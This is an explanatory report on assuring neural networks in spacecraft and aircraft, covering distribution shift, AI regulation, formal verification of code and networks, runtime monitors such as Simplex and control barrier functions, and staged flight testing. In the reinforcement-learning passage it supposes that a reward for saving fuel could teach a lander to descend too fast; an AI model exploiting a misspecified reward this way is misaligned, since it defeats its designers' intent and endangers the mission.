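Like the rule of three, generalisation bounds assume that the test examples come from the same mix of conditions as real use. In Pai's definition, the probability of failure depends on P(x), the distribution of inputs, so it can rise sharply when that distribution changes, even if the network stays the same.

Suppose the boulder detector makes errors on 0.1% of images with a high Sun and 5% of images with a low Sun, which casts long shadows. If 10% of the test images have a low Sun, the average error rate is 0.59%. Near the Moon's south pole, the Sun is always low, so the error rate would be 5%, more than eight times the test result, even if every image were inside the operational design domain. ECSS warns that inputs can stay within the tested range but come more often from the part where the network performs badly.

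Developers can correct for a change like this if they have measured the error rate separately for each condition and know the new mix of conditions, but not if the change introduces a condition they never tested. A network normally produces an output for any image of the right size, even one unlike anything in its training data. NASA lists confidently wrong outputs and unpredictable behaviour on new inputs among the hazards of AI.

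NASA distinguishes two kinds of change over time. Data drift is a change in the inputs, such as when dust slowly collects on a lens. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input. If a new lander has longer legs, a 40-centimetre boulder that used to be dangerous may now be harmless, which would make its old label wrong. NASA wants projects to monitor both and to decide in advance how much drift should trigger retraining. This is practical for a satellite that photographs the Earth for years, but a lander's final descent is too short for it.

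### Where the rules stand

In its handbook, NASA recommends that projects use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical, unless the appropriate authority has approved a safety case and measures to control the risk. A project may use AI in safety-critical code if it has a vetted plan for development, training and testing, and can explain why it needs AI and whether other checks will apply to the AI's actions. NASA also states that there is not yet a provable way to certify AI for safety-critical roles, so each approval is a judgement about a particular case. NASA still expects human oversight and independent verification. A learned component must also satisfy the agency's ordinary software engineering rules, even though some of them, such as code coverage, are poorly suited to it.

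The ECSS handbook of November 2024 offers guidelines for European space projects but excludes category A, software whose failure could cause a death. ECSS notes that its existing quality requirements suit deterministic control software but not learning systems, and that space agencies leave each project to define its own AI standards.

EASA has gone furthest towards binding rules, though only for aviation. On 10 November 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act, and it has opened a public consultation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). EASA expects the proposed specifications on trustworthy AI to maintain the current level of safety. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal prepares for AI that assists people or works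 with them, and a second, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards those requirements.

On 3 June 2026, EASA also published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, draft guidance that extends to systems that act with little or no human intervention. EASA (2026) accepted comments until 12 August. A lander's boulder detector would resemble such a system, because nobody on Earth could correct it in time. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) insists that AI cannot lower safety expectations. Yet according to mefby, the draft would let a developer use an assurance level one grade lower if the AI makes operations safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. The braking system illustrates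 the argument for this, since even an imperfect warning may help pilots who would otherwise have none. The argument is weaker if pilots come to rely on the warning and pay less attention to the signs.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is at an earlier stage. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that the 31-page document outlines an approach but gives no dates for adopting AI. One of the roadmap's seven principles is to use existing civil aviation processes, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. An American research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

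The closest equivalent to DO-178C for machine learning will be ARP6983 / ED-324, a joint standard from the American organisation SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE. Its planned publication date has slipped from 2023, in the ECSS handbook, to June 2026, in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and its working group's page, *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

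| Document | Status in December 2026 | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, handbook topic 8.25 | Published guidance | Machine learning, language models, AI agents |
| ECSS, machine learning handbook | Published guidance | Supervised and unsupervised learning |
| EASA, NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rules | Data-driven AI, including supervised and unsupervised learning |
| EASA, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Also reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and language models |
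| FAA, roadmap | Published plan | AI in general |
| EUROCAE and SAE, ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft standard | Machine learning, with a separate report on reinforcement learning |

Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into learning assurance because the network learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, from rewards for good results. Developers have no fixed set of labelled examples to inspect, so they have to check the simulator and the reward. A reward for saving fuel, for instance, could teach a lander to descend too fast. EASA's draft covers the technique, while EUROCAE's analysis of the gaps in ED-324 is planned for publication in June 2027.

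A spacecraft developer that uses a language model would probably buy it from a company that trained it on data the developer cannot inspect. It is also hard to define an operational design domain for a system that accepts any text. In its topic, NASA asks projects to verify where a model came from, check its components for tampering and plan for changes by the supplier. According to mefby, EASA's draft would allow language models only under strict limits on how critical their function is. EUROCAE's list of planned documents includes none specifically about them.

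## What can mathematical proof establish about flight code and neural networks?

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that flight software or a neural network may receive. Formal verification replaces some of that testing with mathematical proof, which can cover every input in a stated set. Engineers have used it on flight control programs for more than twenty years, and researchers can now apply it to some neural networks. But a proof may establish the wrong property or depend on an assumption that fails in flight.

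### What a proof covers and what it leaves open

If a program has few possible inputs, testers can try them all. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) estimates that a 32-core computer could do this within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, which have about 134 million combinations. At the reported speed of 320 tests per second per core, the same computer would need about 57 million years to test a program with two 32-bit inputs.

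A proof uses the program's structure to cover every possible input. Suppose the software replaces any throttle command above 100% with 100% and sends all other commands unchanged. Every command is either above 100% or not, and in both cases the software sends at most 100%.

The proof doesn't show that 100% is the right limit. If the engine overheats above 80%, the specification is wrong and the proved program will still damage the engine. A proof can also depend on a wrong model of the world. Engineers could have proved that the horizontal velocity value always fits into 16 bits at Ariane 4's speeds, but that proof would not have applied to Ariane 5.

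Proofs about source code also assume that the compiler, which translates the code into machine instructions, makes no mistakes. Engineers can avoid this assumption by using a formally verified compiler, such as CompCert, or by proving properties of the compiled instructions. Both approaches still assume that the hardware works correctly, because a proof about a program does not hold after radiation changes one of its instructions.

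A proof therefore rules out certain causes of failure but does not give a failure rate. It can also justify the kind of prior confidence that greatly reduced the number of test runs needed in the earlier Bayesian example.

### Three ways to prove properties of code

**Model checking** explores every state that a model of the program can reach. It suits programs that run several tasks at once, whose errors may appear only when the tasks' steps run in a particular order. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a tester will see few of them. In 1997, NASA researchers used a model checker called SPIN on part of Remote Agent, the AI software that later briefly controlled the Deep Space 1 probe, and found five errors. In 1999, a similar error in a part they had not checked stopped the software in flight.

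**Static analysis** examines code without running it, often by calculating the range of values each variable can take. If an altitude lies between 0 and 10,000 and the program multiplies it by four, the result can reach 40,000, which overflows a 16-bit signed integer. The calculated ranges may be wider than the real ones, so an analyser can raise false alarms, but a sound one never misses an error of the kind it checks for. In 2003, an analyser called Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's 132,000-line main flight control program could not overflow, divide by zero or make similar errors. It later proved the same for a version of the docking software of Europe's ATV cargo spacecraft.

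**Theorem proving** can establish much more complex properties, such as that a program does exactly what its specification requires. A person or an AI model writes the proof, and a small program checks every step. The best-known software verified this way is seL4, an operating system core that keeps programs on the same computer from interfering with each other. Boeing has flown it on an experimental uncrewed helicopter.

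*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that the proof of seL4 took about 20 person-years and is about 200,000 lines long, while CompCert took about three person-years. seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), which works out to about 23 lines of proof per line of code and 435 lines of code verified per person-year. At that rate, verifying the Orion capsule's 750,000 lines would take about 1,700 person-years.

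### The proofs that Claude wrote

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026)). Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026). That is about 900 times as many as seL4 needed.

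The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned some of these tests into proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that, for 239 test entry points, the compiled program exits normally on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed and had to fix some of them before it could complete the proofs.

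The proofs concern the compiled code, so they do not rely on the compiler, only on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. They do not show that the libraries give correct answers, so an image library could return the wrong picture for every file and still satisfy the proved property.

Nobody can read 180 million lines, but the proof checker makes that unnecessary. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that a language model's mistakes do little harm in this work because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. Reviewers still need to read the statement Claude proved and decide whether it is the one they wanted proved.

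If proofs took less work to produce, they could change how developers check flight code. A supplement to DO-178C already lets developers replace some tests with proofs, and they could repeat a machine-written proof after every software update. But flight programs have to meet deadlines and run many tasks at once, while Claude's proofs cover test programs that do one thing at a time.

Making proofs easier to produce would help less with wrong requirements than with ordinary programming errors, which caused only a minority of the incidents in Prokop's study. The Hakuto-R lander's software, for example, rejected a sudden jump in measured altitude, as its developers intended. They could have proved that it would always do so, and the lander would still have crashed.

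### Bounding a network's output by hand

A neural network is also a program, so engineers can try to prove that its output stays within limits. Suppose a tiny network sets a lander's throttle, y, from its excess speed, x, which lies between 0 and 2. It has two ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, x − 1)

y = h₁ − h₂

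The engineers want to prove that y is always between 0 and 1.

The simplest method passes the input interval through the network one operation at a time. Since x is between 0 and 2, so is h₁. The value x − 1 is between −1 and 1, so h₂ is between 0 and 1. This gives a lower bound on y of 0 − 1 = −1 and an upper bound of 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are valid but too wide to prove the requirement. The lower bound is too low because it combines h₁ = 0, which occurs only if x is 0, with h₂ = 1, which occurs only if x is 2.

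Exact search considers each unit's "on" and "off" states separately. The unit h₁ passes x on unchanged throughout the range. If x is at most 1, h₂ is off and y = x, which is between 0 and 1. If x is above 1, h₂ is on and y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The requirement therefore holds in both cases. This example has only two, but a network with n undecided units can have up to 2ⁿ.

Bound propagation avoids checking the cases separately by enclosing each undecided unit between two straight lines. Over this range, h₂ is at most x/2, so y is at least x − x/2 = x/2, which is never negative. An upper limit on y requires a line that h₂ never falls below. The line 0 gives y ≤ x, so y is at most 2, while the line x − 1 gives y ≤ 1.

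| Method | Bounds on the throttle |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 |
| Straight lines, with 0 below h₂ | 0 to 2 |
| Straight lines, with x − 1 below h₂ | 0 to 1 |
| Exact search | 0 to 1 |

Modern tools search for the best lines automatically. Even the best lines usually leave some slack at each undecided unit, and in a large network the slack adds up from layer to layer. If the final bounds are too wide, the tool splits the inputs into smaller ranges, or fixes a unit as on or off, and recalculates. This combination, known as branch and bound, keeps the number of cases down because many groups need no further splitting. If the tool runs out of time, it has not established whether the network is safe.

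### ACAS Xu and Reluplex

The standard test case for these methods is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. It normally looks up its advice in very large tables, so researchers trained 45 small networks to replace them. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

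A network with 300 units has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of on and off states, far too many to try. In 2017, Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues published Reluplex, a solver that adapts a standard method for systems of linear inequalities. It temporarily allows units to violate the ReLU rule, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into on and off cases only if repeated repairs fail. One property they checked was that the network never outputs an advisory that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

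The early proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same 186 problems are still in use, but tools now get 116 seconds for each.

### How large a network can current tools handle?

The 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in its main track. Each consisted of a network, a set of inputs and a requirement for the tools to prove or disprove. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, using bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It was used in only 18 problems, where the tools had to determine whether slight changes to an image, affecting anywhere from one pixel to all of them, could alter its classification.

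A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove things about it. One benchmark uses six much smaller image classifiers that researchers had trained specifically to make proofs easier. The winning tool spent up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 problems about them and left 2,994 undecided, including 14% of the problems about one network. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are also difficult. The researchers who proposed the two image transformers in one benchmark shrank them to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make proofs easier.

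For image classifiers, the usual requirement is that no small change to a given picture alters the answer. This can be proved for far fewer pictures than the classifiers label correctly, as results for two of the six networks show. Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 255.

| Largest change to each pixel's brightness | Right on the original image | Proved right under every such change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
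| 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Training a network to withstand larger changes made it less accurate on ordinary images. Even the better network's error rate is far above what a landing would require. Each proof covers only small changes to one chosen picture, so it does not apply to the next picture the camera takes.

The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect or unsupported answer in the main track. The winner gave one such answer and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant, came second with 3,108 solved problems and no wrong answers. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. In the long term, they want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, as theorem provers do for code.

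Many verification tools use exact arithmetic in their proofs, but computers round numbers, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it, even if a proof places it within the limit. A proof about a 32-bit network also doesn't apply to the 8-bit version that runs on a flight processor.

### From the network to the vehicle

A proof about a network alone does not show that the vehicle is safe. An ACAS Xu network could give reasonable advice at every moment and still cause a collision by repeatedly switching between left and right. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a separate competition for closed-loop behaviour, in which the network's commands move the vehicle and the vehicle's new state becomes the network's next input.

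To verify a closed loop, a tool starts with a set of possible states, such as all positions and speeds in a given range. It bounds the network's commands for that set, uses the equations of motion to bound the states one step later, and repeats. The vehicle is safe over the period checked if none of these sets contains a collision or another forbidden state.

The bounds tend to grow with each step. Suppose a spacecraft is up to 1 metre to either side of its path, and its network always corrects half of the error, so the real error halves at every step. A tool that bounds the network separately finds that the correction is between −0.5 and 0.5 metres, but does not record that it always points back towards the path. Adding the two ranges gives an error of up to 1.5 metres after one step, when the real error is at most 0.5 metres.

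| Step | Largest real error | Calculated bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 metre | 1 metre |
| 1 | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
| 5 | 3 centimetres | 7.6 metres |
| 10 | 1 millimetre | 58 metres |

Rotation causes similar growth. If a tool stores each set of states as an upright box, a square set that turns by 45 degrees needs a box with sides 1.4 times as long. After eight such turns, the sides are 16 times as long, although the real set has not grown.

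Tools can reduce this growth by writing later states as formulas in terms of the starting state, so that the correction and the error in the example cancel properly. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool that calculates simple boxes first and uses such formulas where the boxes are too loose. CLIPPER can also split the set of states partway through the motion. In two test cases, this made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set into the same number of pieces.

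Engineers can sometimes prove that a vehicle will stay safe without following its motion. If they prove that one step from any state in a safe region always leads to a state in that region, a vehicle that starts there can never leave. Finding a suitable region is difficult, and the problems of this kind in VNN-COMP have only two to six state variables.

### Proofs for docking and attitude control

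Akinwande and colleagues compared CLIPPER with five other tools on 12 standard closed-loop problems. The two spacecraft problems had very different results.

| Problem | State variables | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 steps, 3 seconds | Proved by three of the four tools that could handle it |
| Docking in a plane | 4 | 40 steps, 40 seconds | Inconclusive for all four tools that could handle it |

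CLIPPER completed the attitude proof in 3.5 seconds. Docking has fewer variables but was harder, so the number of variables alone doesn't determine what a tool can prove. Both periods are also very short. The two-hour docking in the earlier capsule example has 7,200 one-second steps. A real capsule also has at least 12 state variables, for its position, velocity, attitude and rotation. Dividing each variable into ten ranges gives 10,000 combinations for four variables and a trillion for twelve.

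*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes work with Stanford on a neural network that steers one spacecraft to dock with another in two dimensions. The researchers proved that, from anywhere in a limited region, the spacecraft would eventually dock and would never hit the other one too fast. The paper calls this a state-of-the-art result but notes that current methods work only for networks with few inputs and outputs and for fairly simple motion.

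A controller that passes every test may still be impossible to certify without changes. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) describes a docking controller that was safe in every test across the whole region. The researchers still had to change its commands in five small parts of that region before they could certify it, because either the tests had missed a danger or the bounds were too loose. Another controller failed some tests, but only from starting points outside the region that the proof had to cover, and the researchers certified it unchanged.

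Developers can also give the network less to do. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), a conventional controller steers a 12-kilogram spacecraft and a network only adds a correction. The method bounds how strongly the combined system amplifies thrust disturbances. This bound is evidence of stability but does not by itself rule out a collision.

All these proofs assume that the equations of motion are right and that the network receives accurate positions and speeds. A stuck thruster or a faulty sensor can make these assumptions false. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), a review of 203 papers, found that most evidence for learned spacecraft controllers still comes from simulation and that any safety claim depends on such assumptions.

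### Why "recognises a safe landing site" is hard to specify

The requirement for a docking network can be a formula, such as a maximum speed at a given distance, because the network's inputs are physical quantities. A landing-site detector receives an image, and nobody has a formula for determining which combinations of a million pixel values show a boulder taller than 30 centimetres.

An image may not show whether a site is safe. A boulder lying entirely in black shadow can produce the same image as flat ground in that shadow. No network can classify both correctly, so none can meet a requirement to recognise every safe and every unsafe site. Engineers would have to require the network to reject any site the image does not show clearly, and define "clearly" in terms of pixels.

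Researchers usually prove the narrower claim that small changes to a picture labelled by a person don't change the network's answer. This assumes that the label is right. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes, but some of these movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a lander moving at one metre per second covers in 10 microseconds.

Another method adds a second network that generates images. In a VNN-COMP benchmark about cars, the generator receives the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. The tools then try to prove that the first network's distance estimate from the generated picture is close to the distance given to the generator. This makes the requirement a simple formula with five inputs, but the proof covers only pictures that the generator can produce, so it does not apply to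 a dusty lens if the generator never draws dust on the lens.

Engineers can still prove useful properties of the software around the detector, for example that the software never steers towards a site that the detector has marked as dangerous. They then have to use tests to estimate how often the detector misses a boulder, or prove the safety of a simpler monitor that can override the detector.

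## How can a spacecraft stay safe when its learned component makes mistakes?

Engineers can put a simpler mechanism between a neural network and the thrusters, an approach called runtime assurance, because they cannot yet prove that the network will always recognise dangerous ground. The mechanism monitors the spacecraft and the network's commands, and blocks, alters or replaces any unsafe command. The network can then make mistakes without causing a failure, provided the mechanism is very reliable and has time to act.

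The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) protects human pilots by taking control when it detects an imminent crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016, when a student F-16 pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system responds to the danger of a crash, whatever its cause, so the same principle would work with a neural network at the controls.

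### Switching to a backup controller

The basic design is the Simplex architecture, from a 2001 paper by Lui Sha. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one, so that the system has the features of the first and the safety of the second. On a spacecraft, the high-performance controller could be a neural network that docks using little fuel, and the high-assurance controller could be a short conventional program that only brakes and backs away.

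The monitor has to act before the danger becomes unavoidable. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no driver could save it. For each command, the monitor can therefore do the following:

1. Calculate where the spacecraft would be after carrying out the command for one step.
2. Simulate the backup manoeuvre from there.
3. Accept the command if the manoeuvre avoids every forbidden state and ends somewhere the spacecraft can safely stay.
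4. Otherwise, switch to the backup.

The monitor rejects any command that would leave the spacecraft without a path to a safe state, so one is always available. Near another spacecraft, the safe state could be an orbit that circles the other craft at a distance without using thrust.

Engineers have to verify the monitor, the switch and usually the backup, but they don't have to repeat this work each time they retrain the network. The parts they verify can be small conventional programs, which are much easier to prove correct than a network. Hobbs and colleagues advise against runtime assurance if a simple controller could do the whole job, because the extra parts add cost and can themselves fail.

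### Filtering commands with a control barrier function

A switch can be abrupt, and it may flip back and forth near the limit and wear out the thrusters. A filter instead changes each command as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive when the spacecraft is safe and zero at the limit.

Suppose a spacecraft approaches a target in a straight line. Its distance is d, its closing speed is v, and its strongest braking is a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it can still avoid a collision if

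h = 2ad − v² ≥ 0

The filter accepts a command only if

dh/dt + k × h ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and k is a positive number that the designer chooses. If h is large, it may fall quickly. As it approaches zero it may fall only slowly, and at zero it may not fall at all, so it never becomes negative.

Let u be the commanded acceleration towards the target. The distance shrinks at the rate v and the speed grows at the rate u, so dh/dt is −2av − 2vu. Putting this into the condition gives

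u ≤ k(2ad − v²)/(2v) − a

In this example, a is 0.1 metres per second squared, k is 0.1 per second and v is 1 metre per second. If the network always outputs full acceleration towards the target, the filter responds as follows.

| Distance | h | Highest acceleration allowed | Command sent to the thrusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 metres | 7 | 0.25 | 0.10, unchanged |
| 20 metres | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
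| 15 metres | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 metres | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 5 metres | 0 | −0.10 | −0.10, full braking |

A Simplex switch would leave the network in control until just before 5 metres and then brake as hard as possible. The filter intervenes gradually, starting at 25 metres. A smaller k would make it start earlier.

Real spacecraft have many limits, so the filter searches for the command closest to the network's that satisfies a similar condition for each one. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a robotic spacecraft that catches a tumbling object. Separate filters for movement, attitude and the arm keep the spacecraft inside a cone-shaped approach corridor, limit its rotation and stop the arm from hitting its body. The team tested the design in simulation.

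The guarantee depends on accurate numbers in the formula. If a weak thruster provides only 80% of the expected braking, a spacecraft that starts to brake at 5 metres hits the target at about 0.45 metres per second. Designers can allow for this by using the weakest plausible thrust in the formula, which moves the braking point to 6.25 metres. They also need a margin for delay. If the monitor runs once a second, a spacecraft moving at 1 metre per second travels a metre between checks.

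A filter also cannot make a bad controller succeed. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) includes a simulated docking problem in which a filter edits thrust commands to keep the spacecraft out of a forbidden zone, but a poor enough network can still miss the dock. Missing the dock may be acceptable if the aim is to save the crew, but not if the spacecraft carries the crew's only supply of oxygen.

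### The European safety cage

The ECSS handbook describes a safety cage, a set of rules that blocks every known path to a catastrophe. Engineers first list the ways the learned component could fail and the effect of each failure, then choose an intervention for each serious failure. An intervention either prevents a change, such as opening a valve, or forces one, such as firing a thruster.

One of the handbook's examples is a network that estimates a lander's distance from the Moon's surface to decide when to fire its engines. The cage has to concentrate on late firing, because that would crash the lander, whereas a lander that fires too early wastes fuel but may still land. A conventional algorithm estimates the distance in parallel, and the cage compares the two results. It also checks whether the network's input resembles its training data. If the estimates disagree, a fixed rule determines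 which to use, and this rule can favour the conventional algorithm more strongly as the lander gets closer to the ground.

The handbook describes a cage for a meeting of two spacecraft in orbit. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard method of combining measurements with the laws of motion, to calculate a range of plausible distances between the two. If the network's estimate falls outside that range, the cage raises an alarm, and the spacecraft can then rely on its other sensors or move away. This catches sudden errors well, but if the filter uses the network's earlier estimates, a slowly growing error can shift the plausible range along with it.

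ECSS advises, "Do not mitigate ML with more ML", because a second learned component adds new ways to fail. It also warns that a spacecraft can pass through unsafe states while control moves to the backup. For example, a lander that switches distance estimates may suddenly calculate that it is 50 metres too low and fire its engines too hard. Engineers therefore have to test the handover as well as the two controllers. ECSS expects better methods will eventually let some AI functions work without a cage.

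### How much a monitor can lower the failure rate

Suppose a network proposes an unsafe command once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one unsafe command in 10,000. If the misses are independent of whatever makes the network fail, the failure rate is

1/1,000 per hour × 1/10,000 = 1 in 10 million hours

This equals aviation's limit for a hazardous condition, although the network alone is 10,000 times worse.

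The calculation also reduces the testing needed. By the rule of three, demonstrating the combined failure rate directly would take 30 million hours without a failure. Engineers can instead run the network for 3,000 hours without an unsafe command and send the monitor 30,000 unsafe commands, all of which it must stop. Each test gives 95% confidence in its result, so both results hold with at least 90% confidence.

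Testers have to create those 30,000 commands in a simulator, because waiting for the network to produce them would take 30 million hours and save no time. One computer could run them in about three and a half days, at ten seconds each. But the commands must resemble the network's real mistakes, because a monitor that always stops full thrust towards a wall may still miss a command that is only slightly too strong.

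The backup can fail too. If one takeover in 1,000 ends in disaster, the failure rate rises to 1.1 per million hours, 11 times the calculated figure. Improving the monitor would then make almost no difference.

### When the network and the monitor share a sensor

A system and its monitor, like separately written programs, can fail together more often than the product of their failure probabilities suggests. Rushby points out in *Architecture, Arguments, Confidence* that some situations are harder than others, and these may be difficult for both.

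A shared sensor can make joint failures far more common than the product. Suppose one in 100 of the network's unsafe commands results from a wrong altimeter reading, and the monitor uses the same altimeter. The monitor calculates that these commands are safe and accepts them all. Its overall miss rate is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001 = about 1.01%

and the failure rate is about one in 100,000 hours, roughly 100 times the calculated figure. If every unsafe command came from a bad reading, the monitor would provide no protection at all.

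Even a perfect proof of the monitor's code would not protect the spacecraft from a sensor error. In the braking example, if the distance sensor reads 2 metres too far, a switch meant to brake at 5 metres will brake at 3. The spacecraft then hits the target at about 0.63 metres per second, even though the software has worked as designed. The 30,000 challenges would not reveal the problem either if the simulator always gave the monitor the true distance.

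The usual remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, preferably of a different type. For software whose failure could end a mission, ECSS also suggests running the network and the cage on hardware that shares as little power, memory and data wiring as possible. Another check can detect readings that are missing, old or implausible. Auto GCAS does not act if its supporting systems have failed, because with wrong attitude data it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But such checks can also reject correct readings, as the one on the Hakuto-R lander did.

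Engineers can avoid the independence assumption in one special case. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, pair a complex program with one so simple that it may have no faults at all. The chance that both fail on a demand is then at most

chance that the complex program fails × chance that the simple program has any fault

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, describe this limit as conservative because it assumes that the simple program, if it has a fault, fails whenever the complex one does. For example, if the complex program fails on one demand in 1,000 and the assessor is 99% sure that the simple one is faultless, the limit on the probability that both fail is one in 100,000. That 99% confidence has to come from proof and analysis, and it covers only the program, so even a faultless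 monitor can accept an unsafe command if its altimeter is wrong.

### What false alarms cost

A monitor can also reject safe commands. Suppose it checks one command a second and wrongly rejects one in a million. It then raises a false alarm every 278 hours on average, or about 32 times a year, while the network proposes only about nine unsafe commands a year. If every alarm stops a satellite's work for a day, the satellite loses about a month of observations each year to false alarms.

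During a landing, a false alarm can destroy the spacecraft because it makes the backup take over. Suppose the descent takes ten minutes, every unsafe command that gets through causes a crash, and one takeover in ten ends in a crash because the backup is less precise.

| Cause of a crash | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe command goes through | 16.7 in 100,000 landings | almost none |
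| Backup crashes after a justified takeover | none | 1.7 in 100,000 |
| Backup crashes after a false alarm | none | 6 in 100,000 |
| Total | about 1 in 6,000 | about 1 in 13,000 |

The monitor stops 9,999 out of 10,000 unsafe commands but only about halves the risk, and most of the remaining risk comes from false alarms. Designers could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more real dangers or leave the backup less time to act.

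The designers of Auto GCAS were so concerned about false alarms that they ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, according to Hobbs and colleagues. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds, so that the system acts only when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. False alarms matter far less for lift doors, because reopening them unnecessarily does almost no harm, while closing them on a person can cause an injury.

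### Testing a learned controller from simulation to orbit

In October 2026, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues reported in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* how they prepared a learned controller for flight. They describe a "trust gap", in which nobody trusts an AI system enough to give it the tests that could earn that trust. Their approach adds real equipment one stage at a time.

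The controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to point a shoebox-sized satellite in low Earth orbit. It had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The network set where the satellite should point, and the attitude control system turned the satellite.

| Stage | Real equipment | Tests before flight |
|---|---|---|
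| Simulation, first with basic equations and then with a detailed model | None | Thousands |
| Processor in the loop | Flight processor | 10 |
| Hardware in the loop | Flight processor, a twin of the satellite's attitude control board, reaction wheels | 8 |
| Orbit | The whole satellite | |

In every stage, the network's commands changed the simulated or real satellite's motion, which determined the network's next input. Traditional spacecraft tests often play back recorded data instead. These tests can show that the software runs, but not that a series of individually reasonable commands leads to a good result.

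The team found two problems in the processor tests and corrected both before the flight. The network was sending commands so often that the satellite had no time to settle between turns, and the calculation of the pointing commands contained an error. The first problem shows why testing in stages matters, because each command could look reasonable by itself. The team skipped tests with robotic arms or air bearings, mainly because the network did not use a camera.

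In orbit, the satellite turned its sensor away from the chosen direction as the Sun came close, and it stayed outside the forbidden zone. The ground simulations matched its behaviour well, usually differing from its attitude by less than 5 degrees, with the largest differences just after big turns. The team made this comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting position and motion. It shows that the simulations were accurate for this flight, but they did not predict the satellite's behaviour in advance.

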